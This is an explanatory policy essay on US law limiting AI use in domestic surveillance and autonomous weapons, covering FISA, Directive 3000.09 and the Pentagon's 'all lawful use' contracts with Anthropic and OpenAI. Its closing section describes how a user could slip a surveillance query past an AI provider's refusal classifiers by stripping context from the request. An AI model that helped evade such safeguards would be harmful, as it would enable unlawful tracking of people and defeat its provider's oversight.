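If Congress does nothing, agencies will generally need an order for each target once the current court approval expires. They could not get orders for 350,000 people. Many of those targets would not qualify for one, since a foreigner can have useful information without being a foreign power's agent.

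### Executive Order 12333

Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan signed in 1981, remains the intelligence agencies' general charter and their main authority for surveillance that FISA does not cover, such as intercepting a satellite link or tapping a cable overseas. Under the order, agencies can intercept communications in bulk, without choosing targets first, for purposes listed in a 2022 order. Bulk interception can also pick up purely domestic conversations, because emails between two Americans may pass through a foreign cable.

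Agencies must follow procedures that the attorney general has approved. Before they target an American overseas with a technique that would need a warrant at home, the attorney general must find probable cause that the person is an agent of a foreign power. Since 2008 FISA had also required a court order, but that requirement was in the same part of the act as Section 702 and expired with it in June. The attorney general's approval is probably now enough for new surveillance carried out abroad. Few people in the renewal debate have discussed this, even though the lapse was meant to pressure the executive.

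No court approves searches of the data either. The Pentagon's intelligence manual requires staff to design searches to return as little irrelevant information about Americans as practicable, and to record their reasons for searching raw data for information about Americans. ODNI's annual report has no count of these searches comparable to the one for Section 702.

The president can amend the order alone. In June, Senators Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley urged the administration to draft a new executive order, if necessary, to fill the gap that Section 702 would leave. Such an order could expand interception overseas, but it could not easily authorise wiretapping inside the United States, because FISA describes itself and certain other statutes as the exclusive means of doing so. A president who tried to authorise domestic wiretapping by order would be acting in Jackson's third category.

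### What the Pentagon means by "collection"

Many of these rules apply once an agency has "collected" information. *DoD Manual 5240.01* (2016), which covers the Pentagon's intelligence offices, including the NSA, defines that word in a way close to ordinary speech. An office has collected information as soon as it receives it, even if it keeps nothing.

Under the exceptions, an office has not collected data that only passes through its computers for a moment, or information that another intelligence agency gives it. It also has not collected material on the internet or in an outside database that an employee only views, without copying, saving or using it.

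Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use*, an essay by anonymous critics of the Pentagon's AI contracts, claims that the government uses "collecting" to mean only the later step of searching a database. This is closer to the Pentagon's older rules than to its current manual. Under rules from 1982, electronic data counted as collected only once an office had processed it into intelligible form, so an office could store intercepted traffic for years without having "collected" it. The NSA's own rules also defined the word narrowly. In 2013 James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, told the Senate that the NSA did not wittingly collect data on millions of Americans. He later compared collection to taking a book off a library shelf and reading it.

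The 2016 definition fixed much of this problem, but the exception for viewing fits frontier models poorly. Suppose a model searches a data broker's servers, reads ten million location records and gives an analyst three names. The office has collected the three names, because the analyst uses them. It is much less clear that it has collected the ten million records, which nobody copied or saved. The exception was written for an employee looking at web pages, who can't look at ten million of them. If the records don't count as collected, the manual's limits on keeping and sharing information about Americans would cover only the three names.

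### Purchased data and the third-party doctrine

The Fourth Amendment protects people from unreasonable searches, and the government usually needs a warrant to search someone's private papers. But in *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a man had no reasonable expectation of privacy in his bank's records of his account. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), it held the same for the phone numbers a person dials, because the caller shares them with the phone company. Under this rule, called the third-party doctrine, the Amendment generally does not protect information that people voluntarily give to a business.

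The Court limited the doctrine in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Without a warrant, investigators had obtained 127 days of a robbery suspect's phone location records, almost 13,000 points. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for a 5–4 majority, held that obtaining even seven days of such records was a search that generally requires a warrant. He reasoned that the records revealed a person's whole pattern of life and that a phone creates them automatically, so people don't really share them voluntarily. Roberts called the decision narrow and wrote that it did not consider other collection techniques involving foreign affairs or national security.

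In *Carpenter* the government had also compelled a phone company to hand over the records rather than buying them. In 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Ron Wyden that it did not read *Carpenter* as requiring a warrant for location data sold on the open market. Its staff needed internal permission to search the American part of its database, and the agency had granted that permission five times in two and a half years. In a letter that Wyden released in January 2024, the NSA acknowledged buying records of internet connections inside the United States, though not the content of messages.

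The agency's argument is hard to accept if *Carpenter* rests on how much the records reveal, because bought records reveal just as much. It is stronger if the case rests on compulsion, since anyone can legally buy the same data. Lower courts have had few chances to decide the question, partly because people rarely learn that an agency has bought their data.

Astral Codex Ten treats location data as the main enforceable exception to the government's freedom to use data it buys. If the Defense Intelligence Agency is right, even that exception does not cover purchases. But the essay goes too far in suggesting that an agency could buy data from Facebook and do whatever it wanted with it. The Stored Communications Act generally bars phone and internet companies from selling the government their customers' messages or account records. The Act mostly doesn't cover data brokers, so they can sell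 data from phone apps and advertising markets.

The executive branch wrote the rules for agencies that buy data, and it can change them. In 2024 ODNI issued a framework that calls for extra safeguards on sensitive commercial data, and the Pentagon's manual also applies to purchased information.

### What a frontier model adds

Surveillance rules have long relied on the difficulty of watching people. Guariglia (2026), of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, testified to a House subcommittee that tracking one person once took a great deal of work. An agency with data on millions of people could examine only a few of them, whatever the law allowed.

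Ordinary software has already weakened this limit, since agencies have used keyword searches and maps of who calls whom for decades. But a keyword search misses people who avoid the keyword. For example, a search for a dissident's name will miss friends who refer to him only as "our man in Ohio", while a model can work out from context whom they mean.

A model can also combine records that reveal little separately. Guariglia gave the example of a person who often visits a mosque's website, responds to its posts and whose phone is near the building during services. A model could infer that the person worships there, although no single record contains the fact. In *Pentagon feud with Anthropic shines light on AI’s role in mass surveillance*, a Bloomberg report by Bang and Gallagher, Sauvik Das, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, made a similar point about personality and political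 leanings. Surveillance law has detailed rules for obtaining records but few for what an agency infers from records it already has.

The change in cost is easy to calculate. Suppose that one million people each post 100 messages a day in public forums and group chats, and that an agency can lawfully obtain them all. Models process text in tokens, short chunks that average a little less than a word. At 40 tokens a message, the calculation is

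1,000,000 people × 100 messages × 40 tokens = 4 billion tokens a day.

At $2 per million input tokens, reading everything costs $8,000 a day, or about $2.9 million a year. Instructions to the model and its written answers would add perhaps a fifth to that cost.

Human readers would need about 278,000 hours to read one day's messages at ten seconds each. That would take nearly 35,000 people working eight-hour shifts. At $25 an hour, they would cost about $6.9 million a day, almost 900 times as much as the model.

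The assumed price is realistic. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it listed input at $1.25 per million tokens, which would make the daily bill $5,000. At the $5 Anthropic listed for Claude Opus 4.5 that November, the bill would be $20,000. An agency could also have a small model discard obviously irrelevant messages first, so that the frontier model read only the rest. OpenAI's cheapest GPT-5 version, at five cents per million tokens, could read the whole day's messages for $200. Government contracts and classified servers would cost more than these public prices, but even with a tenfold increase, the total would still be tiny by the standards of intelligence budgets.

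A model that reads cheaply can still flag mostly innocent people. Suppose that 100 of the million people are in contact with a hostile intelligence service. If a model detects 90 of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else, it will flag about 10,000 innocent people, who would make up more than 99% of its suspects. Investigators would have to check the list carefully, but Guariglia warned that officials short of time may approve the software's results without doing so. In Salon's *AI is raising the stakes in the government surveillance debate* (2026), he also raised the risk of hallucinations, false statements that a model presents as fact.

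There is a reasonable argument for letting software read messages and discard the irrelevant ones, because fewer innocent people would have a stranger read their mail. Analysts could also find spies sooner, and Guariglia accepted that such tools have many beneficial uses in a strategic context. But the argument depends on a rule that prevents officials from asking the model new questions about people whose messages it discarded, and no statute contains such a rule for purchased data.

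### What agencies have done so far

The public record shows more purchasing and negotiating than use of frontier models on Americans' data. Bang and Gallagher report that US agencies, including the Defense Department, have bought browsing and location data, and that the use of AI to analyse such data is growing. They don't identify a specific operation in which an agency ran a frontier model on that data.

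The most specific evidence concerns the NSA. According to a New York Times account that Bang and Gallagher cite, Anthropic agreed to let the agency use its technology on classified material gathered under FISA, but refused to allow bulk collection and analysis of unclassified commercial data on Americans. The account describes the two sides' discussions but does not establish what the NSA did afterward.

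Civilian agencies are publicly known to have gone further. In March 2025 Axios reported that the State Department was using AI to review the social media accounts of tens of thousands of foreign students, looking for apparent Hamas supporters whose visas it could revoke. Later that year 404 Media reported that Immigration and Customs Enforcement had bought tools from Penlink, including one that draws on location data from hundreds of millions of phones. Neither report showed that the agency used a frontier model, but a frontier model would make both kinds of work easier.

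### Is mass domestic surveillance already illegal?

In February 2026 Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, said that mass surveillance of Americans was illegal and that the department had no interest in using AI for it. OpenAI also cited existing law when defending its Pentagon contract. This position has support in law. It is a crime for officials to wiretap people inside the United States without legal authority. ODNI says that neither individual FISA orders nor Section 702 permits bulk collection, and Congress ended the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' phone records in 2015.

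Critics answer that the government counts only interception as surveillance. In a statement of 26 February, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said AI could assemble scattered, harmless-looking data into a picture of any person's life. He argued that, to the extent this was legal, it was only because the law "has not yet caught up". Patel (2026), in *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*, likewise warns that the Pentagon could use commercial models to surveil Americans.

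Both sides can be right because they mean different things by "mass domestic surveillance". Intercepting Americans' private calls and emails without suspicion is already largely illegal, apart from what agencies pick up incidentally, but if the term also covers analysing bought or incidentally gathered data on large numbers of people, much of it is legal. The reported talks with Anthropic favour the critics on this point, since the Pentagon would have had little reason to ask for permission to analyse commercial data on Americans if it considered the practice unlawful.

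The critics' most alarming example, a model that gives every citizen a "presumed loyalty" score, is less convincing. Astral Codex Ten claims that the government could lawfully do this, but the Pentagon's manual forbids collecting information on Americans solely to monitor activities that the First Amendment protects, and the Privacy Act of 1974 restricts federal records of how people exercise First Amendment rights. An agency would also need an authorised intelligence purpose, and measuring general loyalty is not one. A narrower task would pass these tests more easily. For example, an agency could ask a model to find every phone in a purchased dataset that had repeatedly been at a hostile country's embassy, though the model would have to search everyone else's movements too.

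## What law limits AI in weapons and targeting?

No US statute bans autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. The US military must follow the law of armed conflict whatever software it uses. But the most specific limits on AI in weapons come from Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which the department itself can change or waive.

### The law of armed conflict and US statutes

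The law of armed conflict comes from treaties such as the Geneva Conventions and from the settled practice of states. Commanders may attack only fighters and military objectives. They must not attack if they expect civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage, and they must take feasible precautions, such as checking that a building listed as a barracks is still used as one.

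The laws of war don't mention AI, and they bind the people who plan and order an attack. A commander is judged on the information he reasonably had, so hitting a school can be a lawful mistake if he had good grounds for thinking it was a barracks. It is unsettled how far a model's output counts as good grounds, especially if he knows the model sometimes fabricates information.

Congress has banned a few kinds of weapon outright, including chemical and biological ones, but it has mostly asked for information about autonomous weapons. Under the last three annual defence authorisation acts, the Pentagon must tell Congress when it changes Directive 3000.09, report each year on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves or deploys, and give notice of waivers. The act for fiscal year 2025 also includes a statement of US policy, with no penalty attached, that AI should not weaken the principle that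 humans must carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

### What Directive 3000.09 covers

The Pentagon first issued the directive in 2012 and reissued it in January 2023. Officials often describe it as keeping a "human in the loop", but CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* points out that the 2012 version didn't require one or use the phrase. The 2023 version doesn't either.

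The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) defines a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, even if a person is watching and can stop it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected, such as a particular flotilla but not a type of ship.

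For example, an operator who sends a drone against four tanks he has seen beside a bridge is using a semi-autonomous weapon, even if the drone steers itself and decides when to fire. If he tells the same drone to destroy any tank of that model in the valley, the drone is an autonomous weapon because it selects which tanks to hit.

The directive doesn't apply to mines, unarmed vehicles or cyber capabilities. It therefore wouldn't require approval for a model to break into an enemy's power grid and shut it down without human help.

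### Who decides what is "appropriate"

The directive's central rule is that designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The rule doesn't require a person to approve each shot. A commander could exercise that judgment hours earlier, when choosing the area and the kind of target.

Human Rights Watch (2023) and Harvard Law School's Human Rights Clinic objected that neither version of the directive explains what level is appropriate. In practice, the military service that builds the weapon decides first. If the weapon needs senior review, three top officials check that decision. Commanders in the field then decide how to use the weapon within the limits of its approval. All of these people work inside the Pentagon and don't need anyone outside it to agree.

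### Senior review, exemptions and waivers

An autonomous weapon normally needs approval before formal development and again before the military fields it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both approvals. The under secretary for research joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition joins them for the second.

At the first review, the officials check that the design allows for human judgment and accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. The weapon must also finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or request more input from an operator. At the second review, the officials check the test results, the operators' training and the plans for monitoring, and confirm that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it does not work as intended.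 Lawyers review the weapon at both stages.

A modified weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, targets or surroundings differ substantially from those the officials approved. Developers replace frontier models every few months, so someone in the department has to decide whether a new version differs "substantially" from the old one, and the directive contains no test for this.

Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from senior review. Supervised autonomous weapons are also exempt if they defend bases or crewed ships and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks and aim at objects rather than people. Similar exemptions apply to supervised weapons that defend drones and to some non-lethal weapons, such as jammers, used against equipment. Officials must document any decision that an exemption applies.

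In cases of "urgent military need", any of the officials involved can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the review. The directive doesn't define the phrase or set an expiry date for a waiver. Even with a waiver, the testing rules still apply, and each service must still review the weapon's legality.

The review may have been rare in practice. A Pentagon spokesperson said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through it, according to Breaking Defense (2023). The public couldn't tell whether no proposed weapon had met the criteria or officials had waived the review for those that did.

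### Three roles for a frontier model

A frontier model can help with an attack in three ways, and the directive fully covers only the last.

| Role | Status under the directive | Senior review | Other limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising intelligence | Outside it, since the model is not a weapon system | No | The commander's duty to check targets; surveillance rules on Americans' data |
| Proposing targets | Semi-autonomous if the model is part of a weapon system; unclear for separate planning software | No | The commander's duties under the law of armed conflict |
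| Selecting and attacking targets | Autonomous weapon | Yes, twice, unless exempt or waived | The law of armed conflict and a legal review of the weapon |

A model in the first role might read a thousand intercepted messages and report that a warehouse holds missiles. An error may kill people, but the directive treats the model like any other office software. The Pentagon's 2020 ethical principles for AI call for reliable and traceable systems, but like the directive, they are department policy, not law.

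In the second role, a model ranks the warehouse above twenty other sites and recommends striking it first. The directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon covers systems that identify and prioritise potential targets, as long as an operator still makes the selection. It is less clear whether planning software such as Palantir's Maven, which fires nothing itself, is a weapon system. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat the whole chain of software leading to a strike as a weapon system in its own right. Models that propose targets would then fall under the testing rules, but they still would not need senior review as long as a person selected the targets.

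In the third role, a model picks the warehouse and launches the strike itself. Anthropic's contract exception for fully autonomous weapons applied to this role.

The second role can move closer to the third without any change in the software. An officer who studies each proposal for an hour is selecting targets, but if he approves hundreds a day at a few seconds each, the model is making most of the decision. The directive classifies the system the same way in both cases. It sets no minimum review time and doesn't require the officer to see the evidence behind a proposal.

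### What the military has done with Claude

The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2026 that the US military had used Claude in the January operation that captured Nicolás Maduro, then Venezuela's leader. The report relied on unnamed sources, and Anthropic declined to say whether the military had used Claude in any particular operation. Claude's role has not been publicly established, and it may only have summarised documents.

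Information about Claude's role in Iran also comes from press reports. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* says Claude "reportedly" helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the war. "Orchestrate" could mean anything from sorting intelligence to proposing targets.

The Pentagon has been more open about xAI's Grok. In court filings that became public in June 2026, it confirmed that Maven had used a government version of Grok during the war. Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said the system supported strikes on 2,000 targets within 96 hours, or about one every three minutes. The government was opposing a lawsuit over a data centre, so it had a reason to stress Grok's value. Many people worked in parallel, and planners had probably chosen some targets before the war, so the average doesn't show how long anyone spent on each target.

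Early in the war, a US strike hit a school beside an Iranian Revolutionary Guard naval base in the city of Minab, killing an estimated 120 children, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story carried by NDTV. The Pentagon opened an investigation. NOTUS reports that the military had labelled the school a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data. In that account the error came from the data and not from a model, but a model that proposes targets from an old database will repeat its mistakes faster than a human analyst would.

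The Pentagon told Bloomberg that its AI does not "autonomously select or strike targets" and that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions". If that is accurate, the military has used models only in the first two roles, where the directive requires no senior review. In April, however, the department approved a new, unpublished targeting doctrine. According to Bloomberg, which reviewed it, the doctrine describes future systems in which AI starts an action and humans monitor it, and says the speed of war may require "completely autonomous systems".

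### The dispute over flexible wording

The military's best example for leaving "appropriate" undefined is defence. A warship facing a dozen incoming missiles may have less than a minute to shoot them down, and it could be sunk if a person had to approve every shot. The directive already covers this case with a specific exemption, limited to supervised systems that aim at objects. Rules on autonomy can therefore be precise without slowing the military down, and the example doesn't show that "appropriate" has to stay undefined everywhere else.

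A broader argument rests on the speed of change and rival programmes. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told NOTUS that any policy on this technology may be outdated within six months and must take account of what adversaries are building. Defense Secretary Hegseth made a similar case on 30 September, when he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to build and supply autonomous systems. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*, a Reuters story, cites an estimate that drones have caused about 70% of Russian casualties in Ukraine. Human pilots have steered most of those drones, so the figure is better evidence of the value of cheap drones than of autonomous ones.

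Two days earlier, Hegseth had signed a memo on weapons that shoot down drones. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, lawyers should finish reviewing such a weapon within 10 days of receiving the information they need, and commanders must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon. An official who rejects a request must sign an explanation. This makes refusing a request harder than approving one, though it may be sensible for a base under drone attack.

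Vague wording has also hindered the military. According to Lawfare, some Pentagon leaders read the 2012 directive as a barrier to developing autonomous systems at all, although it only required a review. A clearer rule might have let the military develop more of these systems.

Critics worry first about reliability. In the GAO survey of ten Pentagon AI projects, six officials said their teams had identified risks in using the system in operations, KJZZ reported. Careful teams look for risks, so that finding isn't damning by itself. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) notes that the administration's budget request would cut the Pentagon's operational testing office by two-thirds. This is more worrying because the directive relies on that office to set testing standards and evaluate the weapons it oversees.

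Critics also worry that a machine can't refuse an order on grounds of conscience. US soldiers must disobey clearly unlawful orders, and a commander who wants to massacre civilians normally needs many people to go along with him. With a thousand autonomous drones, he might need only a few. Democratic Senator Kirsten Gillibrand told NOTUS that lethal decisions "require a conscience, not just an algorithm". Senator Ruben Gallego, also a Democrat, said that taking humans out of these decisions makes it easier to go to war.

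This argument is weaker for long-range weapons, because a crew that fires a missile at coordinates already knows little about who is there. It is much stronger for machines that would replace soldiers at a checkpoint or in an occupied city, because those soldiers can see the people they are told to shoot. Better testing would not address it, since making a weapon more reliable also makes it more likely to carry out an unlawful order as given.

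### Changes to the rules in 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security that replaced the Biden administration's 2024 memorandum, according to Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026). The White House's *NATIONAL SECURITY PRESIDENTIAL MEMORANDUM/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered a review every year after that. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 text is still the latest public version.

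Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 update, told NOTUS he wasn't very worried about another revision, because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. He still thought Congress should write the central role of human judgment into law.

Liang reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee's June draft of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2027 would put the review process into statute. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system and stop it, and the military would have to keep records of how the system selected targets, which investigators could check after a strike like the one in Minab. The draft would also ban the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, though not for choosing nuclear targets. It keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" without fully defining it. The House version would mostly require the Pentagon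 to update its own directive.

Neither version is law. The House passed its bill by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July, but the Senate's has been stuck since a procedural vote failed that month, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), a law firm's briefing. Staff were still negotiating a compromise in mid-November. If Congress does not pass a final act by 3 January 2027, both bills expire and the new Congress, with the Democratic majorities elected in November, will have to start again. Senator Jack Reed, who co-wrote the bill that most of the Senate's language on autonomous weapons comes from, is in line to chair the Senate Armed Services Committee.

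## What does a contract for "all lawful uses" permit?

A contract for "all lawful uses" lets the government use a model for anything the law does not forbid. Since the law places few limits on the use of purchased data or autonomous weapons, the clause mostly lets the agency's own lawyers decide which uses are allowed. The Pentagon started asking AI developers for this clause in September 2025, and its dispute with Anthropic began with that request.

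### How the Pentagon came to demand the clause

Before then, the Pentagon had used Claude under Anthropic's usage policy. According to Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in its lawsuit against the department, that policy had an addendum for government customers that prohibited uses including lethal autonomous warfare and mass domestic surveillance. Anthropic says the department raised no objection and granted the company a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting.

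The department first insisted on "all lawful uses" in September 2025, while negotiating with Anthropic over putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI portal. Anthropic offered to loosen its policy but kept two exceptions. It would not allow lethal autonomous warfare, because an error by Claude could kill civilians or US troops. It also would not allow mass surveillance of Americans, because it thought the law had not caught up with AI.

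Anthropic wrote this account for a lawsuit, but the Pentagon's later policy is consistent with it. The Pentagon issued its AI strategy on 9 January 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). In the strategy, Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days, by 8 July. He also wanted models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications", as quoted in R Street Institute's *Tech leader*.

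Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave him three days to accept the clause. *A Tale of Three Contracts*, a post by the blogger thezvi that relies partly on private sources, reports that the two sides had agreed on most of the contract by then. In one remaining dispute, the Pentagon offered to promise human oversight and the ability to override or disable the system "as appropriate", but Anthropic's lawyers thought those two words would let the department ignore the promise whenever it liked. Amodei refused the clause, and Hegseth moved to blacklist the company.

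OpenAI signed its own agreement for classified networks on 27 February, the day the deadline expired. It had begun negotiating two days earlier, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, later called the deal "definitely rushed". On 2 March the company announced additional wording on surveillance.

On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with seven companies for "lawful operational use" on classified networks, according to *Pentagon strikes deals with 7 Big Tech companies after shunning Anthropic* (Valinsky, 2026). The companies were SpaceX (which owns xAI), OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, Amazon Web Services and the start-up Reflection. OpenAI and SpaceX had already agreed in principle to any lawful military use, according to the Greek newspaper To Vima (*ΗΠΑ*, 2026). Oracle soon became the eighth company.

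Much of the contracts' wording is still secret, so The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"* could only presume that the other companies had accepted OpenAI's terms. TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia* reports that several of them have said their technology will not be used for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, but these public statements are not contract terms.

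The best documentary evidence comes from a freedom of information lawsuit. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes more than 400 pages of contract papers, many heavily redacted. They include OpenAI's agreement for classified networks but not the other developers' equivalent agreements. The "System Oversight" section of OpenAI's agreement is completely blacked out. The public therefore knows OpenAI's limits mainly from the passages the company chose to publish.

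### One search under three contracts

Suppose a Pentagon office buys a month of phone location data for one city. An officer asks a model to find every phone that was at any of six anti-war protests and to rank the owners by how many they attended. Department rules forbid collecting information on Americans solely to monitor protests, so he writes that his purpose is to find out whether a foreign government is organising the protests. That stated purpose makes the search at least arguably lawful.

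The table shows how three kinds of contract would treat it.

| Contract | What it forbids here | Who decides first | What the developer can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage policy with named exceptions (Anthropic) | The search, even if it is lawful | The office | Claim a breach or stop supplying models, if it learns of the search |
| Lawful use with cited laws (OpenAI) | Probably the search, as far as it covers Americans | The office, unless OpenAI's filters block the request | Block the request, if its contract allows that, or terminate for breach |
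| Unqualified lawful use | Nothing, unless the search is clearly illegal | The office's lawyers | Decline to renew |

Under Anthropic's terms, the officer could not defend the search by showing that it was legal. Examining a whole city's movements without individual suspicion fits the ordinary meaning of mass surveillance. But US law has no standard definition of "mass domestic surveillance", and the exact wording of Anthropic's exception is not public. The office might argue that studying a few thousand protesters is not "mass" surveillance. A developer can also rewrite its policy before the next contract. OpenAI banned military use until 2024, and Google dropped a similar ban on weapons and surveillance in 2025.

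OpenAI's first published terms would probably have allowed the search. They barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information "as consistent with these authorities", meaning the Fourth Amendment, FISA, Executive Order 12333 and similar rules. An office that followed those rules would also have followed the contract.

The March wording is much stricter. According to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". The department also "understands" this to prohibit deliberate tracking or monitoring of Americans, including through "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". On a plain reading, this forbids the protest search and goes further than the law.

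Brad Carson, a former under secretary of the Army, welcomed the new wording but showed how an "evil" Pentagon lawyer might get around it. (Anthropic partly funds a political group that Carson co-founded.) In the passage thezvi quotes, Carson's imaginary lawyer argues that "surveillance" has a technical meaning in FISA, which the contract cites, and that this meaning excludes analysing bought data. The lawyer adds that "tracking" and "monitoring" imply persistence, so a single query is neither.

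The FISA argument is weak. FISA defines "electronic surveillance", a narrower phrase than the one in the contract, and if the lawyer were right, the contract's words about commercial data would have almost no effect. The persistence argument is better, and might justify asking who was on one street corner on one afternoon. The protest search is harder to justify because the model has to follow each phone through six events, which looks a lot like tracking.

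The word "intentionally" creates another gap. A former Pentagon official told The Intercept (2026) that it was a "get out of jail free card". The officer could say he was looking for foreign organisers and swept up Americans incidentally, though this excuse is weak if he asked for a ranking of everyone in the crowd.

The wording also leaves out many people who live in the United States. A former CIA lawyer who writes as inrearkansas points out in *On AI Red Lines in Defense Contracts* that "U.S. persons and nationals" excludes undocumented immigrants and foreigners in the country legally but temporarily. This gap would not help the officer much, since location data doesn't show who is a citizen, but it could matter a great deal if an agency started with a list of foreign students.

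OpenAI says the department also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use the services without a new agreement. The contract language the company quoted does not include that promise. Carson doubted that the contract contained it, because such a promise would keep OpenAI's tools out of urgent intelligence work during the Iran war.

Under an unqualified clause, the office's lawyers would need only a plausible argument that the use is lawful. As inrearkansas explains, doing something that is only arguably illegal does not breach a promise to act lawfully, and few court rulings settle what is illegal in national security matters. A developer that sued over the protest search would have to prove that the government may not analyse location data it bought, a question courts have hardly addressed.

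The remedies are weak under all three contracts. OpenAI says it could terminate its agreement if the government broke the terms, but it has not published the termination clause. Ordinary federal contracts require a supplier to keep working while a dispute is pending.

Under the procedural alternative that inrearkansas prefers, the developer would review each new kind of use and could withdraw its product from bad ones. The office in the example would have to tell the developer before its first search of this kind, and nobody would need to define "surveillance" in advance. The Pentagon would almost certainly refuse. It has already accused Anthropic of seeking an "operational veto", although Anthropic denies ever asking for a role in approving operations.

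### Does the clause freeze the law at signing?

OpenAI says its contract refers to the surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today", so use of its models would remain subject to those standards even if the government later changed the rules. This wording matters only if the rules become looser, because a stricter law would bind the Pentagon regardless of the contract.

The published text supports OpenAI's reading only for Directive 3000.09, which it cites by date. It gives no date for Executive Order 12333 or "applicable law", and cites FISA only by its year of enactment. Anonymous critics in Astral Codex Ten, who consulted a national security lawyer, called the company's interpretation highly non-standard. They noted that the opening permission, "for all lawful purposes", is also undated, and that later clauses do not automatically override it. Almost all the legal opinions thezvi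 found also went against OpenAI.

OpenAI's position has some support, because courts often presume that a contract incorporates the law in force when the parties signed it. OpenAI's head of national security partnerships has said the company intended this. But a contract's wording takes precedence over the presumption, and "applicable law" most naturally means the law of 2027 for a search that an agency runs in 2027. A court would also give little weight to an intention that only one side held.

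The difference may already matter for Americans overseas, because FISA's requirement that the government get a court order to target them expired in June, after OpenAI had signed. The Pentagon probably can use OpenAI's models on messages it gathered without such an order if the contract follows current law, but not if it applies the law as it stood at signing. The March ban wouldn't settle this, because it covers only domestic surveillance.

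Freezing the rules would achieve less for weapons, because even the 2023 directive does not require a person to approve each attack. The contract bars the model from independently directing autonomous weapons "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". That sentence has no date, so it probably follows whatever policy the Pentagon adopts. The directive's date appears in a separate sentence about testing.

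The Pentagon might be able to set aside a policy without rewriting it. Its January strategy created a Barrier Removal Board that can waive any non-statutory requirement that slows AI delivery, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. A developer that wants a rule to stay fixed would do better to copy its text into the contract than to cite it.

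### How far technical safeguards limit use

*What exactly does "all lawful use" of AI mean?* (2026), from the Federation of American Scientists, argues that company red lines matter only if enforceable technical and contractual safeguards back them. OpenAI relies heavily on technical safeguards. It trains its models to refuse some requests and runs classifiers, programs that check requests and answers for forbidden uses. It also supplies the models only through the cloud and has its own security-cleared staff work with the military.

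If the model refuses to run the protest search, the search doesn't happen, whatever the office's lawyers think. But OpenAI may not be free to build a model that refuses. According to thezvi, the Pentagon and Anthropic both believed that a developer would break an "all lawful use" contract by designing its safeguards to refuse lawful requests. OpenAI says it retains "full discretion" over its safeguards but hasn't published the term that gives it this right. The critics at Astral Codex Ten thought none of OpenAI's other protections would work without that discretion.

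The Pentagon has asked OpenAI for a model that rarely refuses. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reported that contract papers released in the lawsuit called for a version with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says it rejected this language in a draft and that the final contract omits it. A Justice Department lawyer first confirmed to The Intercept that the document was the signed contract, but after its reporters contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told them to disregard the confirmation. None of the released papers was marked as a draft. It is unclear from the public record whether the signed contract contains the language, but even by OpenAI's account, the department asked for it.

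President Trump's June memorandum on AI in national security complicates OpenAI's position. It tells agencies to ensure that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system that the military depends on, or materially modify it without the government's approval. A classifier that blocks a lawful search arguably prevents use of the system. Officials could resolve any conflict by approving the classifiers in advance, but the Pentagon would then be approving the checks on its own conduct.

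A classifier can also check only what the officer sends it. He could first use ordinary software to pick out the phones, then give the model a list of numbered devices with their visits to six map coordinates. The request would not mention protests or Americans. OpenAI could catch this by matching the places and dates to news reports, but only if it were looking for such requests and could examine them on a classified network.

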